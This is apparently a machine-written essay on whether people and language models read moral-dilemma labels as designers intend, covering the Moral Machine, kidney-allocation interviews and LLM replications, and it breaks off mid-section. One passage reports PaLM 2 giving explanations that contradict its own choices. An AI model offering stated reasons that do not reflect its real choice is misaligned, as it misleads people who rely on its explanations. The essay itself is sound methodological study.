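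This affects what the status result means. Eight kinds of pairing remain after the exclusions: two pair a homeless person with an executive, two pair a homeless person with an ordinary adult, and four pair an ordinary adult with an executive. If the program drew them equally often, half of the one-on-one scenarios had no homeless person in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that players had no preference between an executive and an ordinary adult, but spared either over a homeless person with an AMCE of 0.70. The overall AMCE would be 0.35, and a reader would probably take it as evidence that people favour those at the top, when these players had only disfavoured the homeless.

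Awad and colleagues report, as reassurance, that adding the excluded characters back gives a similar result and effect size. This shows that the estimate does not depend on which scenarios they dropped, but it also weakens the evidence that players were responding to status. The excluded characters appear in 16 of the original 24 pairings, and several differ from their opponents in ways that have little to do with status, such as being pregnant or having broken the law. If the effect is about as large with these characters as without them, its size does not indicate that status influenced players' choices.

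The researchers change their wording again when they compare countries, writing that people in countries with a wide gap between rich and poor "also treat the rich and poor less equally" in the game. They have now used the same choices to support claims about perceived social value, status and finally wealth. An executive and a homeless person differ in all three, as well as in health, safety and probably life expectancy, and we can't tell from the players' choices which of these differences they were responding to.

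Descriptions of the fitness attribute have shifted in the same way. The supplement calls it physical fitness, the data file codes its lower level as "Fat", and the article describes the result as sparing athletes over overweight people. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) summarise it as a preference for people who are "fit (healthy)". If professional readers of the study switch between fitness, weight and health, players presumably did too. Because the fitness effect is fairly small, a modest belief about health could account for all of it.

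### A doctor or a patient?

The only report of players disagreeing about a figure comes from two philosophers, Furey and Hill (2020). In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, they point out that a figure with a medical symbol could be a doctor or a patient. One of them had asked relatives to play, and the relatives disagreed about which it was and reached different judgments about what the car should do.

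This anecdote doesn't show how common the misreading is, because Furey and Hill do not say how many relatives played or how many saw a patient. It does show that ordinary players can make the mistake and that it can change their answers. Furey and Hill also say that the project did not control for the order of the scenarios, but Awad and colleagues counterbalanced the order and found similar effects at each of the 13 positions.

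Mistaking doctors for patients also does limited damage to the results. The published status result excludes doctors. In gender scenarios, a male doctor always faces a female doctor, so a player who sees two patients is still comparing a man with a woman. In species scenarios, the choice is between a pet and a human, whatever the human's job. The misreading matters mainly for the ranking of individual characters, where doctors came just below the pregnant woman and the children. If some players mistook doctors for patients, doctors may belong even higher, or lower if those players felt that the sick have the strongest claim to be saved.

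### What the description button can show

A player who was unsure about a figure could click a button to open a description and read that it was, for example, a female doctor. Awad and colleagues split their results by whether players had seen the description, but neither the article nor the supplement's account of this check gives the number of players who had. Anyone with the data could work it out, because the file records whether the player clicked the button for each outcome.

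The researchers concede that some characters may be hard to recognise, especially on a phone, where the figures are smaller. When players had the description open, the effects were larger, but all kept the same direction, and their order changed in only one case. The researchers conclude that visual ambiguity did not inflate their estimates of the effects and may have lowered them.

Stronger preferences among players who clicked to read the descriptions could mean that some of the other players failed to recognise the figures and chose more or less indifferently between them. But players decided for themselves whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful, or may already have cared about who the victims were, and either group might show stronger preferences with or without the text. The text may also have influenced their choices, since a player who reads "homeless person" in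 a list may take homelessness to be relevant.

The description of a figure only tells players which word the designers had in mind. Players can learn from it that a figure is a doctor rather than a patient, but not whether a homeless person is ill or an executive has children, because the words "homeless person" and "executive" don't specify those things any more than the drawings do.

The researchers say that in their scenarios characters "were recognized as adults, children, etc. with 100% certainty", and that outcomes were equally certain. That stipulation is about what the car knows, but players had to recognise the characters themselves and could doubt the outcomes. People know that cars have seat belts and airbags, so some may have thought the passengers would survive hitting the barrier, despite what the skull implied, and spared the pedestrians for that reason. The small preference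 for pedestrians over passengers might therefore partly reflect beliefs about who survives crashes.

### Being forced to choose

Suppose a player recognises every figure, assumes nothing else about them and believes that the victims will die, but thinks that a car should never take people's sex into account. The game gives her no way to say so. She has to kill either the man or the woman, and if she saves the woman, the researchers count her choice towards a preference for sparing women.

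In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, with one question per attribute. About half had to choose between two groups, for example killing children to save elderly people or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

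The two results are compatible if most people regard sex as a tie-breaker at best. When they have to choose by sex alone, nearly all of them lean the same way, which makes a weak preference look strong. Players of the Moral Machine could also decide by who was crossing legally or whether the car had to swerve, and the AMCE for sparing women was much smaller, between about 0 and 0.3 depending on the country.

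Bigman and Gray described the groups in words, yet their participants' forced choices closely matched the overall pattern in the Moral Machine. This is some of the best evidence that misread drawings did not create that pattern. The study also shows why forced choice and ambiguous labels are separate problems. Clearer labels would not have helped the 97.9%, who already understood "men" and "women", and a third option would not reveal whether those who still favour the executive are thinking of wealth or of dependants.

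In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected to the wording of the third option. The first two options said "kill", while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, which would have been less attractive. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But as Awad and colleagues point out, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%.

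The reply also contains new data from sliders that players could adjust after a session, one for each of the nine attributes, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equality. The site had initially set each slider to an estimate based on the player's own choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. But the pattern was similar among players who had moved the slider in question.

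Status was the one clear exception. Players' choices favoured high-status characters, but on the slider they mostly opted for equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices reveal an implicit bias that players would be unhappy to see a car act on. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if players had read the homeless figure as a sign of poor health. Players who sacrificed him because they expected him to die soon anyway could sincerely answer, on a slider labelled as a preference about social status, that status should not count. The slider data cannot distinguish between a hidden bias, a belief about health and a wish to look good.

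The third option is also a label that respondents can read in different ways. Paulo and colleagues note that treating a man and a woman "equally" could mean tossing a coin, or ignoring who they are and letting the car stay on course. In the second case, the woman dies only because she is in front of the car, which is impartial but gives the two people unequal chances. They asked 102 people to judge dilemmas about age, gender and status (a doctor or a homeless person), and specified the third option as random choice, alternation or inaction.

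| Third option or dilemma | Share choosing the third option |
|---|---|
| Inaction | 76.1% |
| Random choice | 67.0% |
| Alternation | 61.1% |
| Gender dilemma | 89.5% |
| Status dilemma | 73.5% |
| Age dilemma | 41.2% |

So the exact meaning of impartiality made a difference of up to 15 points. For age, most people now preferred to save the child, whereas most of Bigman and Gray's respondents had wanted equal treatment. Paulo and colleagues think the different wording might explain this, but caution that the studies are hard to compare. The popularity of inaction is also ambiguous, because a person may choose it out of impartiality or because killing by doing nothing feels less bad than killing by swerving. Across all these studies, few people wanted a car to consider gender when they had a way to say it shouldn't, but the finding for age is much less settled.

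### Could countries differ because they read the figures differently?

Awad and colleagues estimated the nine effects separately for 130 countries and found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preferences for younger and higher-status characters were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also favoured women and fit characters unusually strongly.

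To rule out an effect of language, the researchers repeated the clustering using only the responses for which players had not opened the description. The clusters were essentially the same, so differences between the ten translations of the descriptions cannot have caused them. But this check does not rule out an effect of the drawings, because the responses it keeps relied on the pictures alone, where misrecognition is most likely.

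"The Moral Machine experiment" also treats it as reassuring that the clusters resemble established cultural groupings, and that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49). These patterns suggest that the differences between countries are not noise, but they don't show whether the differences are in values. Neighbouring countries with a common history could share an idea of what an executive is as easily as a view of what executives deserve.

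Background beliefs could plausibly explain two of the published correlations. One is that, across 98 countries, higher economic inequality went with a stronger preference for high-status characters (a correlation of 0.41). Awad and colleagues propose that people get used to inequality, or that egalitarian norms shape both the economy and the answers. But players in a very unequal country may also associate homelessness with greater hardship and expect a homeless person to die sooner. They would then sacrifice the homeless figure more often than players elsewhere who care just as much about status.

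The other correlation is between sparing women and an index of women's health and survival (0.29, across 104 countries). The researchers interpret it as showing that men seem more expendable where societies devalue women's lives less. But the index includes the ratio of female to male life expectancy. Where women outlive men by a wider margin, a player who wants to save the most years of life has more reason to save the woman. The researchers do not claim to have found the causes of these correlations.

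Misrecognition alone is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. Suppose players who recognised the status figures had an AMCE of 0.5 in every country and the rest had no preference. By the formula for mixed readings given earlier, a country would have an AMCE of 0.2 only if 60% of its players had failed to recognise an executive or a homeless person. A gap of 0.05 would require only 10%, and many pairs of countries are that close. Age is the safest comparison because the figures for children and elderly people are easy to recognise, though beliefs about how long the elderly live could still vary.

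Players in different countries also found the game in different ways. *Inside the Moral Machine*, an account by the project's team, describes surges of traffic from fans of livestream celebrities who played the game on camera, and says it was very popular on Japanese Twitter and the Russian-language network VK. Some players may therefore have heard a streamer say who the figures were before seeing them for themselves. A whole country's results could then reflect one streamer's interpretation of the figures.

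Researchers could run a first test on the existing data, because the file identifies each player and records the country and whether the description was open. They could compare the same player's choices with and without the description open, within each country. If the differences between countries arise because players misrecognise the drawings, those differences should shrink once players have read who the characters are.

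That test would not rule out differences in background beliefs, which the data do not record. To detect them, researchers would have to show the figures to new samples in several countries and ask who each one is, how healthy they are, how long they will live and who depends on them. They could then compare the choices of people in different countries who gave the same answers. Any remaining gap in their choices would be much better evidence of a difference in values.

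## Do people who use the same attribute use it for the same reason?

Two respondents in the ferry dilemma understood every label as intended but saved the cleaner for different reasons. A set of interviews about who should get a kidney transplant shows how many reasons people can have for using the same attribute.

### Twenty interviews about kidneys

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public. They wanted to know whether the simple statistical models that researchers fit to moral choices resemble how people decide.

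The interviewers first explained that patients waiting for a kidney often need dialysis, which filters the blood for many hours a week, and that their average life expectancy on dialysis is 5–10 years. Participants then imagined joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They said which features of a patient should and should not count, and the interviewer asked about any features on a prepared list that the participant hadn't mentioned.

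Next, participants thought aloud while making three choices, each between two patients. The profiles gave six attributes: years of life gained from the transplant, number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. For the first pair, the interviewer chose two attributes that the participant had called relevant and had each favour a different patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers. Of the 20 participants, 14 chose Patient A in the second pair and 12 did in the third.

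The researchers list which participants gave which reasons. The table counts them for four attributes.

| Attribute | Why it mattered | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Years on the waiting list | A sign of urgent need | 5 |
| | Time spent ill or on dialysis | 6 |
| | A fair place in the queue | 4 |
| Drinking or smoking history | A forecast of how the patient would look after the kidney | 7 |
| | Blame for past conduct | 3 |
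| Obesity | A sign of how well the transplant would go | 10 |
| | Responsibility for one's condition | 2 |
| Working hours after the transplant | A sign of quality of life | 3 |
| | Future contribution to society | 1 |

These counts are rough, because someone missing from a row may have had that reason but not mentioned it. The sample was also small and leaned liberal on social issues, but it was large enough to show that people's reasons for using each of these attributes varied.

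Ten people gave at least one of the three reasons for counting waiting time, and five of them gave two. One participant who treated waiting time as a sign of need said that a patient with a year to live should come before someone who had waited ten years but needed the kidney less. This participant would disregard waiting time when better information about need was available.

Four participants counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. They apparently took those numbers from the interviewer's remark about life expectancy on dialysis. A survey without that remark might have found a different threshold or none.

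Drinking and smoking were not in the profiles but came up in the earlier discussion. The interviewers' script asked about past behaviour "that might have caused their kidney disease", which may have led respondents to think about blame, but more people used the information to predict how a patient would treat a new kidney than to assign blame. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, a focus group study, reports a similar split. One participant spoke of patients who need an organ "due to negligence", while another thought it justifiable to pass over heavy drinkers and smokers because transplants work less well for them.

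There may be more than two reasons. *An empirical bioethical examination of Norwegian and British doctors' views of responsibility* distinguishes four grounds on which a health service might give such patients lower priority: a penalty for past conduct, making people bear the costs of their choices, breach of an agreement, and a worse prognosis. It adds that few of the doctors surveyed are likely to have had these distinctions in mind. Some respondents may therefore have no single reason for their answers.

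People also differed in how they used an attribute. Three participants considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, and others thought dependents mattered only if they were young. In all, 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. When a choice was hard, eight people based it on one attribute, while four gave each patient points.

### A different reading or a different reason?

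While a divergent reading is a disagreement about the patient, a different reason is a disagreement about why a fact about her should count.

Participants differed both in what they assumed about dependents and in how they thought dependents should count. In the third pair, Patient A had a dependent but would gain fewer years of life than Patient B. One participant chose A after imagining that the dependent was a child, who would be a young adult by the time A died. This assumption, like the beliefs participants added in the think-aloud studies of health choices, affected the argument, which would make no sense for an elderly parent, another example of a dependent in the interviewers' script. Another participant did not think two dependents gave a patient a stronger claim than one, because the suffering would be enormous either way, and a more detailed profile would not change that view.

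Respondents may favour the patient who has waited longer because they believe that people who have waited longer are closer to death, or because they think whoever joined the queue first should be treated first. One way to tell these reasons apart is to state in the profiles that both patients could live equally long without a transplant, and see whether respondents' choices change. Those who used waiting time as a sign of urgency would no longer have a reason to consider it, while those who cared about the queue would still favour whoever joined first.

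People can hold the same beliefs about the patients and still use an attribute for different reasons. Suppose two respondents both think that the patient who has waited seven years is closer to death and joined the queue first. One cares only about preventing the earlier death, and the other cares only about the queue. A placebo test would show no difference between them because they believe the same things about both patients, and asking who each patient is or how ill they are would show no difference either. To tell the respondents apart, the researcher would have to ask why waiting time matters, or show them a patient who joined the queue first but is in less danger than the other patient.

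### When one person's answers change

Reasons can also vary within a person. Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependents should matter. Another had said working hours were irrelevant, then used them in the second pair as a sign of quality of life. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said more information about the patients could change their minds.

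The two fixed pairs came from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. The analysis of that paper's larger study included 52 people, who made 60 kidney allocation choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and attributes shuffled. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12–14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five people made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

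Carelessness is unlikely to explain the changed answers, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They also changed their answers more often when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Some may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case their answers could change even if their values didn't.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions of models of the same person from different sessions matched on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement within a person comes from fitting each model to only 60 answers. When the researchers simulated people who applied a fixed rule perfectly, the predictions from different sessions still matched on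 only 89% of pairs. Fitting error could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement within a person.

The interviews suggest another source of instability. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who lack information may make different assumptions on different occasions. If someone pictures a patient's dependent as a child one day and as an elderly parent another day, her answer may change even though her values haven't.

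A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), could not settle which explanation is right. The 404 people analysed changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6–20% of the time on average. Some came to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what they cared about. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even when collected over several sessions, cannot show why people change.

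### What a linear model would report

Researchers often summarise choices like these with a linear model, which gives each attribute a fixed weight per unit and adds up the results. Most versions work with the logarithm of the odds, but the problem is easier to see with plain probabilities:

chance of choosing A = 50% + *b* × (years A has waited − years B has waited)

Here *b* is the weight of waiting time, and the two patients are otherwise identical. Suppose three respondents each have one of the reasons from the interviews. The table uses invented numbers to show how many percentage points each respondent adds to a patient's claim for the four waiting times that Boerstler and colleagues used.

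| Reason | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | Fitted weight per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 6 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 6 |
| Place in the queue | 6 | 18 | 30 | 42 | 6 |
| Time on dialysis, from five years | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 6 |

The third respondent adds nothing for a wait of one or three years and 30 points for anything longer. If the four waiting times appear equally often, the best-fitting straight line through those values rises by 6 points a year. The estimated weight is therefore the same for all three people, and a researcher would conclude that they value waiting time equally.

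A more flexible model would notice the third respondent's threshold. It would not separate the first two, because they make the same choices.

Even the threshold may reduce the model's accuracy only slightly. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted several kinds of model to the choices that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. A linear (logistic) model correctly predicted 90% of new choices in one study and 89% in the other, while a model that allowed thresholds predicted 90% in both. They also simulated a person who gave credit for waiting only after six years and considered only whether there were any dependents, not how many. The linear model misrepresented how this person decided but still predicted 74% of the choices, compared with 76% for the more flexible model.

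The model's predictions become unreliable when waiting time starts to indicate something else. Suppose the hospital in the example used to count waiting time from the first day of dialysis but now counts it from registration, which can be years before dialysis begins. Patient A registered seven years ago and has not yet needed dialysis. Patient B registered a year ago but has been on dialysis for six years. The model compares only their recorded waiting times, seven years and one year, and predicts that respondents will choose A 86% of the time.

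The respondent who cares about the queue will indeed choose A 86% of the time. The other two cared about what waiting time used to indicate. If they now apply the same points to years on dialysis, the one concerned with urgency will choose A 14% of the time and the one concerned with suffering 20%. The average is 40%, so the three would choose B more often than A. Under the old rule, the same model would have predicted 86% for a choice between seven years and one, close to the true average of 84%.

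A real rule has changed in the opposite direction to the invented one. When the United States revised its kidney allocation system, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) announced that waiting time would run from the start of dialysis, even for patients whom a transplant centre accepted later. This suits people who care about time on dialysis, but someone who cares about the order of joining the list could see it as queue-jumping.

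### From answers to priorities

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) built people's choices into an allocation method. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and the researchers wanted to break ties between sets in line with public opinion.

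The researchers first asked 100 people which features of a patient ought to count. Age came up 80 times, health-related behaviour 53 times and general health 44 times. The prompt had given age as an example, which probably raised its count. Another 289 people then chose between patients who were 30 or 70 years old, drank alcohol once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These attributes make eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, and everyone judged all 28.

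To turn the choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing patient *i* over patient *j* is

*p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

where *p* is a patient's score. The most popular patient, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, received a score of 1. A 30-year-old who rarely drank but had skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.10. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the cancer patient over the drinker about 70% of the time.

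In simulations, the ordinary algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients of every kind. When these scores were used to break ties, the highest-scoring patients were matched nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Most of the effect was on patients whose own or donor's blood type already made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with almost equal ones in the same order changed very little, so the ranking mattered far more than the size of the gaps between scores.

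The scores don't show whether heavy drinkers ranked low because respondents blamed them or because respondents expected them to damage the new kidney. If respondents were predicting damage, a former heavy drinker who had been sober for ten years should rank higher, but she might not if they were assigning blame. The method gives her the same score either way, because the profiles described only drinking before diagnosis.

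Freedman and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. They say whoever sets the priorities should have access to expert advice, such as on the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. This advice would correct mistaken beliefs about the patients but would not show why people ranked the drinkers lower.

### Is this a validity problem?

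Researchers can correctly predict more choices of the same kind even if people use an attribute for different reasons. People can also agree on a rule without sharing a reason for it. For example, a committee can vote to give priority to long waits even if one member is thinking of suffering and another of respecting the order of the queue. A researcher who reports only that "respondents gave weight to years on the waiting list" makes no claim about why they did.

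People's different reasons for using an attribute become a problem when the researcher names the value behind it. Among the ten people who explained why waiting time mattered, only four mentioned a fair place in the queue. A researcher who reported that the public believes in "first come, first served" would misdescribe the other six, and one who reported a concern for urgent need would misdescribe about half.

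Reasons also matter to people who have to accept the decisions. One interview participant worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. Keswani and colleagues argue that for people to trust a system in moral matters, it has to weigh the relevant factors in a similar way to them, as well as reach the same decisions. That is a reasonable demand if someone has to explain to a patient why another person got the kidney.

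Researchers can collect new choices when the rules change, but they need to know which changes require it. A researcher who thinks that waiting time is about the queue may see a new rule about when dialysis counts toward waiting time as a technicality. Only a researcher who knows that some respondents were thinking of dialysis would see that the old weights no longer apply.

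## Do language models read scenario descriptors as the designers meant them?

A person who reads "homeless person" may picture someone who is ill. It is less obvious what it would mean for a language model to read a label one way or another, but researchers don't have to decide whether models picture anything. They can look for a model's reading in three places:

- the assumptions it states when someone asks it to explain a choice
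- its answers to direct questions about the scenario, such as how long the homeless person is likely to live
- the change in its choices when the vignette specifies a detail that it had left open

Specifying a detail in the scenario gives the best evidence, because it tests whether a belief about that detail affects the choice. Suppose a model spares an executive over a homeless person in 80 of 100 runs and explains that the homeless person is probably in poor health. The researcher adds a sentence saying that both are equally healthy, and the model still spares the executive 80 times. Unless the model ignored the new sentence, its explanation did not give the real reason for its choice.

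A model's explanation can even contradict the scenario. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) found that PaLM 2, an early Google model, leaned slightly towards saving the smaller of two groups. When asked to explain its choices, it often replied "Because this will result in the death of fewer people", although it had picked the option in which more people died. It may have mixed up which group would die, in which case its choices reflect a preference for saving the larger group, the opposite of what was inferred. But it often gave the same reason when the groups were equal in size, which makes it more likely that the reason was a stock phrase.

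### When drawings become words

Takemoto tested language models on scenarios from the Moral Machine, replacing the drawings with sentences because the models accepted only text. In one scenario, the car would kill three elderly pedestrians "who were flouting the law by crossing on the red signal" and spare the three people inside it. He generated 50,000 such scenarios and gave them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and gave 10,000 to GPT-4.

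Written labels remove one problem, since nobody can mistake the word "doctor" for a patient, but they introduce others. A player who had not opened the description saw a red light, while the models read that the pedestrians were "flouting the law", which sounds like a criticism. Differences between a model's AMCEs and the human ones could therefore come from the respondent or the label. For example, three of the four models mildly favoured less fit characters over athletes, whereas human players favoured athletes. A fairer comparison would use only the players who had opened the description.

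Later studies also varied the wording. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) reduced each scenario to two short items, such as "a boy" and "an elderly man". It dropped the choice between swerving and driving on because models reacted to the word "swerving" itself. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) kept the website's descriptions. Takemoto returned to his earlier method in the largest replication, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026).

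| Study | What the model chose between | Question | Languages | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takemoto (2023) | Two cases, each listing who dies and who survives | Which case is better for autonomous driving | English | 4 |
| Jin and colleagues | Two characters or groups | Whom the car should save | 107 | 19 |
| Vida and colleagues | Two outcomes, numbered 1 and 2 | "You must choose one of the two scenarios" | 10 | 12 |
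| Takemoto (2026) | As in 2023 | As in 2023 | English | 75 configurations |

These differences may explain why two studies disagree about Llama 3, a model from Meta. Vida and colleagues report that it diverged greatly from human values and preferred saving fewer people. In an example they call representative, it chose to run over an old man, two executives, a boy and a cat instead of a dog. But Jin and colleagues found that the same two sizes of Llama 3, together with Llama 3.1 70B, came closer to human preferences than any of the other 16 models.

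One possible explanation is that Llama 3 treated the number it had to type as the group to save. The prompt told it that it was a self-driving car and had to choose a scenario, so an answer meant to spare a group would have been recorded as killing them. Jin and colleagues' prompt was clearer because it ended with the words "it should save". If this explanation is right, Llama 3's other preferences should also have been reversed, and asking it who dies under each option would reveal the confusion. The explanation is still a guess, because the two studies also differed in other ways, such as whether the model saw its earlier answers.

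Researchers may assign even clear descriptors to different values. Jin and colleagues treat the pregnant woman, who stood for both high status and youth in the Moral Machine, as a special case of saving more lives. They also keep criminals in the lowest tier of social status, so a model that lets a criminal die counts as favouring high status.

### Words in other languages

Translation replaces every label at once. Jin and colleagues wrote 460 vignettes in English and used Google Translate to produce versions in 107 languages. Presenting the options in both orders made 98,440 prompts. They checked a subset of the translations by hand in several major languages and hired people online to assess those in 44 languages.

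Models often answered differently in different languages. In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always chose humans over pets, but it gave animals more weight in a cluster of languages that included Georgian and Filipino. In another cluster, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it had almost no preference between fit and unfit people. For most models, alignment with human answers was not significantly related to how many people speak a language.

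A model might choose differently in Georgian than in English because it learned different values from Georgian texts, or because the Georgian words mean something slightly different. Short labels are especially risky because they give a translator little context. "Stroller", for instance, stands for a baby in the list of characters, but a dictionary will give the word for a pushchair. Researchers could check by asking the model, in Georgian, to describe each character. If its descriptions match the English ones and its choices still differ, it becomes more plausible that the model weighs the characters differently in the two languages.

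Vida and colleagues reused the Moral Machine's own scenario texts instead of machine-translating them, and native speakers translated their instructions. But the models often refused to answer or replied in the wrong form, such as with a Korean or Chinese character instead of a digit. Such failures occurred in 1% of sessions in English and up to 38% in Arabic, with other languages in between. The researchers repeated failed sessions, so the Arabic results come disproportionately from scenarios that the models answered in the required form. If models refuse more often when children are among the victims, for example, that alone could make their Arabic preferences look different.

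### Words turned back into pictures

Some newer models accept images, so researchers can give them the same dilemma as text or as a picture. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models in three modes. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it saw a picture in the style of a video game, with the description written on it. In caption mode, it first described the picture and transcribed the writing, then chose using only its own caption.

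In text mode, models favoured humans over animals, the young over the old, civilians over criminals, the poor over the rich, and the unhealthy over the healthy. These preferences weakened somewhat in caption mode and fell towards zero in image mode for nearly all groups. Since the captions contained the extra detail but not the picture, Yang and colleagues attribute the further drop to visual processing.

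Misreading the text is an unlikely cause, because the models could transcribe it with over 95% similarity, though this doesn't show whether they recognised the figures or connected them with the text. In another experiment, however, the characters' features accounted for 95% of what drove one small model's choices in image mode, up from 58% in caption mode. The model clearly responded to who was in the picture, but apparently more to combinations of features than to one group over another. An average preference near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model treats two groups alike.

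### Does a larger model have better values or better comprehension?

Takemoto (2026) measured how far each model's nine AMCEs were from those of human players. The distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, and size explained half of the variation on a logarithmic scale. Models that wrote out extended reasoning before answering were also closer to humans, especially among small models.

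Takemoto interprets this as an improvement in moral judgment, but better comprehension would produce much the same pattern. Each scenario gives two cases with two lists of characters, and a model that confuses who dies in each case will look indifferent or perverse whatever its values. Large models should make this mistake less often, and working through the lists should help small models most. A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking each model how many people die in Case 1 and comparing only the scenarios where it answers correctly.

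If players' failure to recognise some figures shrank the human AMCEs used as the target, even a model that shared the players' values and understood every word would produce different AMCEs.

### MoralChoice and irrelevant stories

In 2023, Nino Scherrer and three colleagues published MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios that covers a wider range of subjects than driverless cars. Each scenario has a sentence or so of context and two possible actions. Human annotators marked which of ten common moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive", each action breaks. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as one about whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide, both actions break a rule.

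Scherrer's team presented each scenario to models in several question forms. With only one form, a model's tendency to pick the first option could look like a moral preference.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether unrelated text affects the answers. They placed a short story before each scenario, joined by the word "Later". They used ten pleasant stories, such as one about a leisurely breakfast, ten neutral ones, such as brushing your hair after a party, and ten unpleasant ones, such as a smelly drunk grabbing your sleeve at a station. They presented the answers in both orders and calculated results from the probabilities that the model assigned to A and B, so random variation between runs did not affect the results.

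The table shows the average probability of the better action in the low-ambiguity scenarios.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |

Only Llama changed dramatically, losing 30 points after an unpleasant story. It also lost 21 points after a neutral one, so most of the drop looks more like sensitivity to format than a reaction to unpleasantness. The high-ambiguity scenarios support the same interpretation, because neutral stories shifted answers about as much as unpleasant ones did. Each model's answers shifted by 10 to 21 percentage points on average in those scenarios.

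The content of the stories mattered more when models judged other people's behaviour. Shaw and colleagues took 500 everyday situations from another dataset, Norm Bank, and asked the models whether each was good, acceptable or wrong. GPT-4.1 gave "wrong" an average probability of 55% with no story, 61% after a neutral one and 87% after an unpleasant one. For Gemma, the figures were 51%, 47% and nearly 100%.

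The models may have read the stories as relevant to the scenarios. People seldom mention a detail for no reason, and the word "Later" suggests that the same person is in both parts. In one case, Qwen's written reasoning connected a story to the scenario by supposing that "maybe the user is in a bad mood". Shaw and colleagues add that models sometimes considered what a person would be *likely* to do after such an experience. The researchers wanted a moral choice, but the question "Which of the following would you do?" can also reasonably be read as a request for a prediction.

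Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not consistently help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to it. This weakens the case that the models simply misunderstood, though small models may be bad at following such an instruction. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective. They could test their stories by asking the models what each story implies about the person in it.

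### Instant answers and thinking

Many models now have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared this mode with instant answers in five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Madur wrote 100 scenarios, asked each model about each scenario three times per mode, and took the majority verdict.

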